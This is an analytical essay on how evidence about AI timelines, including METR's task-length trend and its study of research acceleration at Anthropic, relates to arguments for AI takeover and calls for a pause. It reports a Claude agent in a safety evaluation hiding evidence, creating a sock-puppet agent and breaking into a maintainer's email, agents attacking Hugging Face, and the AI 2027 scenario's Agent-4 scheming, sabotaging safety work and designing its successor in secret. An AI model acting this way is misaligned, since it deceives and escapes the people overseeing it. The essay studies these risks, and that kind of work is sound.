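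The staff figure is hard to interpret. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives one interpretation, in which Anthropic would value having its AI as much as having its technical staff do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. The post considers an uplift of that kind very unlikely. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports eight times as many lines of code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

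METR (2026) also objected to Anthropic's staff survey from earlier that year, because METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. In METR's 2025 trial, developers believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. People can make this mistake even if METR's tasks have no flaws, so surveys are fairly independent of METR's task-length curve, but the same mistake makes them weak evidence.

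The AI Futures Project suggests that the trend in staff's answers may be more reliable than their level, unless the bias has grown a lot. The project tracks the gain, which is uplift minus one and which rose from 0.25 to 3 in seven months, or 3.6 doublings. A constant bias cancels out only if staff exaggerate the gain by the same factor each time. If they instead exaggerate the whole uplift by a factor of 1.2, the true uplift rose from 1.04x to 3.3x, and the gain doubled almost six times. A modest bias in the early answers can therefore greatly change the estimated growth rate.

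Revenue has the least in common with METR's tests, because customers don't pay for models to do well on those tests. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* finds that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualized 8-fold rate in 2026. These rates mean doubling times of about seven, five and four months. They closely resemble METR's doubling times, but this may be a coincidence, because a task twice as long need not bring in twice the money.

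The combined growth rate could also have risen without either of the main companies speeding up. OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so combined growth moves towards tenfold as Anthropic becomes a larger part of the total. Revenue is good evidence that AI has become much more useful, which bears on timelines. It is weaker evidence about autonomy risk, because customers also pay for agents that need constant supervision.

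### Three methods that gave similar dates

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project combined three methods, based on time horizon, uplift and revenue, to forecast when the Automated Coder would arrive. With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three gave similar dates. He was struck by the agreement and took it as some reason for more confidence.

The simple version of the uplift method assumes that the gain keeps doubling at a constant rate. Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2x, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20x. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. The starting value matters a great deal:

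| Present coding uplift | Doublings of the gain to reach 20x | Automated Coder at five months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04x, low end of METR's trial | 8.9 | spring 2030 |
| 2x, Kokotajlo's estimate | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| 4x, Anthropic's staff in April | 2.7 | autumn 2027 |

The group fitted an exponential curve to revenue against the capabilities index and found that revenue rose tenfold for every 15 points. It then guessed what the leading company's revenue would be when it had just built an Automated Coder. If revenue grows sixfold a year, tripling that guess delays the predicted date by seven months. The horizon method requires a similar guess about the required task length.

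All three methods use the chosen trend to find the level of capability at which an Automated Coder becomes possible. The same simulation of computing, staff and AI assistance then converts that level into a date, so an error in the simulation would move all three dates together. The same person also sets the uncertain inputs for each method. Kokotajlo says he guessed them without working out the results, which rules out deliberate matching. But someone who expects fast progress is likely to choose a high present uplift, a low required horizon and a modest required revenue.

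The three forecasters used the same methods, but their overall medians in August were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Some of that spread comes from adjustments they made outside the model. Still, a gap of more than two years suggests that the methods don't determine the date by themselves, and that agreement between one forecaster's methods mostly shows that his guesses are consistent with each other. Such agreement is useful for catching arithmetic mistakes but is weak evidence about the world.

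### METR inside Anthropic

That autumn, METR collected more direct evidence of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff on the project at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to AI, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

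METR's access was unusual but limited. Anthropic also showed METR its own analyses of AI speed-up and its forecasts of how a future model would score, according to METR's summary, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

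METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. The public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

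Including other developers' models lowers the estimated speed-up to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. If the earlier scores were too low, they account for part of the apparent acceleration. METR's public horizon data show a smaller speed-up of 1.2, with the doubling time falling from 131 days to about 110, though the periods and the suites differ.

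METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help competitors. The redactions cover METR's main reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI, as well as its analysis of bottlenecks. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and to disclose where they depended on redacted material. It also says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations. The 80% figure is therefore best treated as an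 informed opinion from people who saw the data.

Press reports described the finding more broadly than METR did. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarizes it as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR had limited its estimate to well-specified tasks, which also dominate its time-horizon suite.

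### What else could have caused the speed-up

nostalgebraist accepts that Anthropic's models sped up and doubts the explanation. OpenAI's models had a similar break in 2024, when they too began improving about twice as fast. Few people credited coding agents then, because agents weren't good enough to have caused it. Each company has sped up once, at different times, and the industry is not now moving four times as fast as before 2024. nostalgebraist therefore suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning simply arrived later at Anthropic than at OpenAI.

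METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, since a company can shift compute to reinforcement learning without increasing the total any faster. METR saw how Anthropic divided its training compute, so its staff could look for such a shift, but the public cannot. The explanation fits METR's view that other factors mattered more in late 2025, but it conflicts with METR's view of why progress was still fast a year later.

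dprkay replotted the index scores and found another pattern that fits. Claude Mythos Preview may have been a one-time jump, with progress afterwards about 1.6 or 1.7 times as fast as before. On public models alone, Mowshowitz thinks someone could argue for a jump and no change of pace at all. Unreleased models make that hard to sustain, and adding the recent ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay's own guess is that the pace was around 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached two only recently.

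Hiring may also have contributed to the speed-up. dprkay notes that of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report, one called hiring the biggest factor and another put it among the top two. A third preferred a non-AI explanation whose details Anthropic redacted. The speed-up is still substantial after these objections, but the share due to AI is much less certain than the speed-up itself.

### From twice the pace to 2027

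Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward, naming the report as the biggest single reason. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a Superhuman AI Researcher, able to replace even the best human research team, in 2027, provided that no one deliberately slows development. In August, even Kokotajlo had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The update also puts the chance of AI able to automate all white-collar work arriving before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

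They take METR's estimates to mean that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Attributing 80% of the doubling to AI on a logarithmic scale gives nearly the same figure (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). The same calculation gives 1.2 for METR's lower value of 1.3, 2.4 for its upper value of 3, and 1.3 for the value of 1.4 that includes other developers.

At 1.7, the speed-up is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although the group had judged in August that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. To turn it into a date, they used several methods:

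| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher | Main input |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 | recent pace of AI progress |
| Extend labour uplift | mid-2028 | staff's own reports |
| Extend the share of research tasks automated | late 2027 | a graph from Anthropic |
| Extend the growth in uplift per index point | July or December 2027 | index scores and assumptions about past uplift |
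| Tom Davidson's simple model | some time in 2027 | assumption that better software alone can keep accelerating research |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7x speed-up | February 2027 | METR's estimate |

The dates agree about as well as those in August, but the methods again overlap, since most depend on Anthropic's progress, its staff's impressions or METR's interpretation of both. Mowshowitz also quotes Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's automation data, which projects that Claude will be close to fully automating the company's research by the end of 2027. This extrapolation further supports the arithmetic, but it isn't new evidence if it uses the same graph.

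The last method in the table needs particular caution because keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate assumes that the estimate is right. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. Suppose that METR would report such a speed-up 80% of the time if it were real, and 10% of the time if the true figure were lower. METR's report would then raise the probability that the speed-up is real from 4% to only 25%. If the model was overconfident and the starting probability should have been 15%, the report would raise it to almost 60%.

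Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in their model but reached no firm conclusion. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had also expected less, predicting a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. But six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5. A starting probability of 4% therefore looks too low for anyone who took Anthropic's figures seriously.

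### Cotra's argument from pace to labour

Cotra draws a larger conclusion from the same study. She calls it the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years, bigger than the attack on Hugging Face. She starts from the claim that AI can double the overall pace of progress only if it makes researchers roughly ten times as fast.

Cotra uses an economic formula called a Cobb-Douglas function, output = labour^a × compute^(1−a), to calculate how much labour must speed up for algorithms to improve faster. For algorithms to improve s times as fast with the same compute, labour must speed up by a factor of s^(1/a). If a is 0.5, as she assumes, and s is 2.5, the middle of her range, the required speed-up is about 6, before allowing for new ideas getting harder to find. It rises to 21 if labour matters less and a is 0.3, and falls to under 4 if labour matters more and a is 0.7. No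 one has measured a well enough to choose between these values.

Cotra calculates a tenfold uplift, meaning that every researcher would get ten days of thinking, reading and experiment design into each day. This differs from having a team ten times as large, which would lose much of its time to coordination. She finds support in informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who now put their uplift at about 12x. However, her formula could also have produced 4 or 20, which makes the agreement less impressive, and people are poor judges of their own uplift.

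If faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research further, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. That conclusion holds only if the process keeps reinforcing itself. Cotra reasons that the uplift from AI must keep growing just to hold progress at twice the old rate, because the human workforce is growing no faster than before and new ideas keep getting harder to find.

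Money could also become a limit. dprkay reads OpenAI's data as showing that daily AI spending by a researcher at the 90th percentile doubled to $7,500 between 10 July and 15 August. Even if the real cost is a tenth of that, dprkay thinks spending can double only a few more times. METR found no bottleneck for the coming year, but outsiders can't see the analysis behind that finding.

### One study for two judgments

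METR used the same access to judge risk in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day. It agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress. The study therefore supports both earlier dates and greater concern about risk, as the horizon curve does.

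Anthropic's public report in August said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the company might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2.03 would hardly change a forecast date, but it determines whether the company has crossed a threshold of exactly two.

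The study uses a different index, unreleased models and evidence from inside a company, so a fault in METR's task suite would not explain its result. Readers who distrusted the horizon curve only because it included few long tasks should now be more confident that progress is fast. The study should be less persuasive to readers who suspect that checkable tasks exaggerate real autonomy, because its published estimate has the same limitation.

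This study is also a second shared source. Lifland and colleagues, Cotra and METR's risk reviewers all rely on it, so their conclusions should count as interpretations of one study. METR also produced the horizon update by Kinniment and colleagues two weeks later, so if its staff tend to overestimate or underestimate acceleration, that bias could affect both. If the late arrival of reinforcement learning explains the speed-up, forecasters have moved their dates too far, and Anthropic has not crossed any threshold that requires AI to have caused it.

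A comparable study at OpenAI by people outside METR would help separate these explanations. OpenAI's models already began improving faster in 2024, so late adoption of reinforcement learning could not easily explain a second acceleration. If AI is now driving progress, OpenAI's pace should have increased again in 2026, and both companies should keep speeding up as their models improve.

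## How dates and takeover are combined in practice

The best-known arguments that combine early dates with an AI takeover use METR's trend mainly to estimate when AI will automate AI research. The case that a takeover would follow rests on other claims, about how companies train AI, how well they protect it and what governments would do. Most of these arguments therefore avoid double counting. Readers can still double count, because they meet both conclusions in one story and may take a year of fast progress as confirmation of the whole story.

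### One scenario with two endings

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, through a series of models that ends with Agent-5. The horizon trend supports one step of the story, the arrival of a superhuman coder. The AI Futures Project explains that if doubling times kept shrinking, by March 2027 AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person years. The scenario assumes that this level of ability is enough for a superhuman coder.

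The forecasters used a different method to date the later milestones. For each one, they estimated how long people would need to reach it without AI, then shortened that estimate to account for AI's help. By this method, an AI that can do all the thinking in AI research arrives in August 2027, and superintelligence follows in December. METR's curve affects these dates only by setting when the sequence starts.

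Predicting a takeover requires further premises, the first of which is that training can give an AI goals its developer didn't intend. In the scenario, Agent-3 flatters people and covers up failures, but only Agent-4 plots against the company. Agent-4's training mostly rewards success at hard tasks, and outside a narrow range of checkable claims, graders can't tell whether it is honest or only appears to be. It comes to value finishing tasks and advancing AI, and treats the company's rules as a nuisance. AI 2027 acknowledges great uncertainty about what goals such systems would acquire. METR's curve provides no evidence for this premise, though the experiments on reward-seeking by Højmark and colleagues give it some support.

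The second premise is that people can't read the AI's thoughts. In the scenario, OpenBrain's models switch in spring 2027 from reasoning in text to passing themselves long lists of numbers, which carry far more information. The AI Futures Project says that if the first AIs to automate research still reasoned in mostly faithful English, the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". In late 2026, GPT-6 Astra still seemed to need written reasoning for most long projects, so this premise could fail even if horizons keep growing on schedule.

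The rest of the scenario depends on security and politics. Chinese agents steal Agent-2 by copying about 4% of it from each of some 25 servers, in less than two hours. China's leading company then stays about two months behind. When researchers find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging safety work, executives cite that small lead as a reason to continue. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

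| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenBrain does with Agent-4 | keeps using it after quick fixes | shuts it down |
| What it builds next | Agent-5, which Agent-4 secretly designs to serve its own interests | Safer-1 to Safer-4, starting with a model whose reasoning people can read |
| Superintelligence arrives | December 2027 | April 2028 |
| Who ends up in control | the AIs | a committee of executives and officials |

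The two endings share the same capability path up to the autumn of 2027, and superintelligence arrives only four months later in one than in the other. People could not have used measurements of task length to work out which ending they were heading for. The slowdown ending is also risky. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' account, talks between the United States and China fail in December 2027, and the two countries reach a deal only in mid-2028, after superintelligence has arrived. Researchers have a single chance to get Safer-4 right. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* gives OpenBrain two American rivals only a month behind it, which changes another premise that the task-length trend doesn't settle.

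The endings aren't meant to be equally likely. The writers started with the story they found most plausible, which became the race ending. They then looked for the most likely way people could stay in control from the same starting point.

Because a scenario combines these premises, evidence for one can seem like evidence for the rest. Suppose a reader gives fast capability growth a 30% chance, scheming AI a 40% chance if that happens, and failed oversight a 50% chance if both do. The chance of all three is 6%. If news of faster progress raises the first figure to 60%, the total doubles to 12%. If the reader decides that *AI 2027* is "coming true" and also raises the other two figures, to 60% and 75%, the total rises to 27%, though the news justifies only 12%.

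The November 2026 estimate that AI's speed-up of research was five months ahead of the scenario applies only to the first of these figures. Lifland and Kokotajlo had also judged in February that most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on pace, but those predictions covered 2025, well before the fictional AIs turn against their makers. Real incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face are a reason to raise the second figure, and readers can count them separately.

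### Christiano's three-year warning

Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers and joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in September 2026. On 9 November he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he meant that AI systems with their own goals would be in charge, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

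His reason, as Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'*, was that AI systems learn in training to get high scores instead of learning to help people, and that they are starting to game the grading. His example came from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. A Claude agent posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete a challenge, and a human maintainer stood in its way. The agent hid evidence of what it had done, created a second agent that posed as a user to vouch for the code, and broke into the maintainer's email. This is evidence about the agent's disposition, but it has no direct bearing on when AI will automate research.

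Christiano (2026) had set out the fuller argument two months earlier in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. AI may be able to do all AI research within several months to several years. Better AI would then do better research, and six months of this might bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He thinks that would produce superintelligence. Companies train their agents to get as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they have done. If developers build superintelligence without much more robust alignment, he expects people to lose control of it permanently.

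METR's trend supports the first step of this argument but gives much less support to the second, that automated research will keep accelerating. Christiano himself calls the evidence on this very uncertain. The steps about reward and alignment need separate evidence.

In September, Paul Christiano put the risk of losing control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. By mid-November, in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he said the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%. If he thought that takeover would happen only through superintelligence, and that superintelligence was just as dangerous as before, a rise from 4% to 10% would mean he considered its arrival within a year two and a half times as likely. A change in his view of the date could therefore explain the whole increase.

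However, the date can't explain how high he puts the risk of takeover. If nobody slows down, he gave superintelligence about a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year, and put the risk of takeover at "significantly more" than 10%. Dividing 10% by a third, he must think there is at least a 30% chance of takeover if superintelligence arrives that soon. That figure depends on his view of alignment. According to Patel, he thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence. He expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, and hopes that AIs will work out the rest during the acceleration.

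Two accounts of Christiano's past views fit this reading. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) remarks that, apart from the timing, Christiano could have described much the same world in 2016, nine years before METR published its curve. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) says he had long believed that AI would take off fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. He already knew the argument for misalignment, but he seems to have lost confidence that there would be time to deal with it.

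In his argument, fast progress brings superintelligence sooner and also makes alignment harder to solve in time. These are separate effects, so he can count both. But his 10% already allows for a fast acceleration, so anyone who raised it after reading METR's study of Anthropic would be counting that acceleration twice.

### The call for a pause

Lifland and colleagues called for an urgent pause, or at least a substantial slowdown, in frontier AI development. They expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and thought companies were not on track to align one. They also thought China could probably steal the method for training it, and perhaps the model itself. Christiano makes a similar case for pausing algorithmic progress until companies can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, a company that saw its AI going wrong might be unable to stop the development, because a thief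 would continue it.

*AI 2027* and both calls for a pause share most of their premises:

| Premise | Support from METR's trend | Other evidence that matters |
|---|---|---|
| AI will soon be able to do most AI research | yes, if growth on checkable tasks carries over to research judgment | METR's study of Anthropic |
| Automated research will accelerate until it produces superintelligence | weak | how fast ideas get harder to find, and how scarce computing is |
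| Training will give AIs aims that their developers didn't intend | none | tests of reward-seeking, real incidents |
| Developers won't notice or fix this in time | some, because fast growth leaves less time | monitoring, progress in alignment research |
| Rivals could steal the leading models or methods | none | security at AI companies |
| A pause is possible and better than carrying on (calls for a pause only) | none | politics in the United States and China |

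The trend also affects the fourth premise by weakening inability arguments. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. If so, assessors who can no longer rely on an inability argument have no compelling argument to replace it with.

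The longer someone expects alignment to take, the less the trend matters to their case for a pause. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, far more than America's lead over China. Suppose alignment takes ten years from the end of 2026. If the Superhuman AI Researcher would otherwise arrive at the end of 2027, people need a nine-year delay. If it would arrive at the end of 2030, they need six years, which is still long. Someone who thinks two years would be enough would want a one-year delay if the date is 2027 and none if it is 2030.

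Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, puts his median for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if no one slows down. His argument for danger explicitly depends on a second condition, that the leading company fails to solve alignment during the acceleration. He argues that in many of these cases, avoiding catastrophe requires a pause or strict limits on the pace within six to 12 months. A reader who expects the company to succeed can accept his date without concluding that such measures are needed.

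People who agree about the danger can still disagree about what to do. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, would like a global pause, but in *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) he objects to the idea that a safety-minded company must stop on its own even if its rivals continue. If a global pause fails, he would rather such companies keep their lead and use it for alignment research at the last possible moment. He and people who want those companies to stop now disagree about how rivals would respond, which capability trends can't settle.

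These public warnings also share some evidence. Lifland and colleagues name METR's study of Anthropic as their biggest single source, and Jurkovic calls it substantial evidence that superintelligence is less than two years away. Christiano's September statement came before the study, so his basic argument is independent of it, although his higher November figures may not be. Mowshowitz, who expects such rapid self-improvement to end in disaster, had already made major changes to his views and made only minor ones after the study, which is the right response if he had already accounted for most of what it contained.

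### Whether earlier dates go with higher risk in surveys

AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers suggest that people don't routinely treat conclusions about timelines and risk as one, since timelines shortened between surveys but the median risk estimate didn't rise. In 2022, 738 researchers gave a combined forecast of an even chance that AI would outperform people at every task by 2060. In 2023, the date from 2,778 researchers was 2047. The median researcher's probability of an outcome as bad as human extinction was 5% in both surveys.

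This comparison is limited because the two surveys had different respondents, and a median can stay the same while many individual answers change. A steady median also can't show whether the researchers who gave the earliest dates were the most worried. To learn that, we would need to compare each person's date with their level of worry, ideally before and after they saw the same evidence.

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, half worried about AI and half sceptical. The worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, compared with 0.12% for the sceptics. Participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could replicate itself, acquire resources and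 avoid shutdown. Yet they expected the answer to even a question this strong to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

When asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of severe harms, the two groups were much closer, at 40% and 30%. Part of their disagreement may have been about when harm would come. But the second question also covered outcomes short of extinction, so the longer timescale can't explain the whole difference. The worried group were specialists, while most of the sceptics were generalist forecasters with strong records. A sample of 22 is too small to separate the effect of timelines from the groups' other differences.

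Even if a survey found a strong correlation, it could be misleading, because any question about risk by a fixed date partly measures timelines. Suppose two people both think superintelligence has a 30% chance of leading to a takeover. One gives it a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year, and the other a one-in-thirty chance. Asked about the risk over the next year, they answer 10% and 1%, even though they agree about how dangerous superintelligence is.

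Fear of AI could also affect timelines, since people who already fear AI may pay more attention to signs of fast progress. Or both answers could depend on something else, such as working at an AI company or having read *AI 2027*. A question about how dangerous superintelligence would be, whenever it arrives, removes the problem of the fixed date but doesn't rule out these other explanations.

### Holding one conclusion without the other

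Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects powerful AI soon but thinks people can make it safe. Kokotajlo and colleagues list him among the company leaders who, by early 2025, had predicted human-level AI within five years. In an essay of 30 November 2026, quoted by Lifland, he wrote that the risks can be "very small" if people make the right choices, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. He supports slowing frontier development but considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. His low estimate of risk therefore depends on how companies and governments act, while Christiano's even odds assume that development continues at full speed. Because of these conditions, the two men disagree less than their estimates alone suggest.

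Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute hold that the risk is extreme whenever superintelligence is built. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2060 could accept this argument, provided that methods and understanding had not improved much by then. For that person, a slower METR trend would leave more time to prevent the danger but would not make superintelligence itself safer.

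In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, wolajacy (2026) opposes a pause and considers never developing superintelligence worse than a "moderate existential risk". The post also argues that progress looks exponential only because investment has grown so fast, and that a pause would scare off investors and probably end the boom. If so, forecasters who extend METR's curve are partly assuming that investment will keep growing as fast. The AI Futures Model already allows for slower investment around 2030, but a sudden collapse in funding would delay its dates much further.

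The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt both conclusions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organizations adapt slowly to new technology. They argue that benchmarks are a poor measure of usefulness at work, since lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions. They also consider catastrophic misalignment highly speculative. They reason that an AI will have to prove itself in less important decisions before anyone trusts it with important ones, and that people have many ways to limit what it can do.

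The 18-fold gap between METR's tests and the research that OpenAI's staff delegate to agents supports the argument about benchmarks. The argument about slow adoption is less reassuring for the scenarios in this section, where AI needs to transform only one organization before progress accelerates. AI companies are eager to use their own models and don't have to wait for customers or regulators. METR found that Anthropic is already improving its models about twice as fast as before, which is evidence that adoption within AI companies can be quick.

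Giving an AI more access as it earns trust isn't a complete safeguard either. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain lets Agent-4 run its cybersecurity because the model is so good at the work, but a scheming model would also do good work. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger if people limit an AI's access no matter how well it performs. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face got online without first earning anyone's trust.
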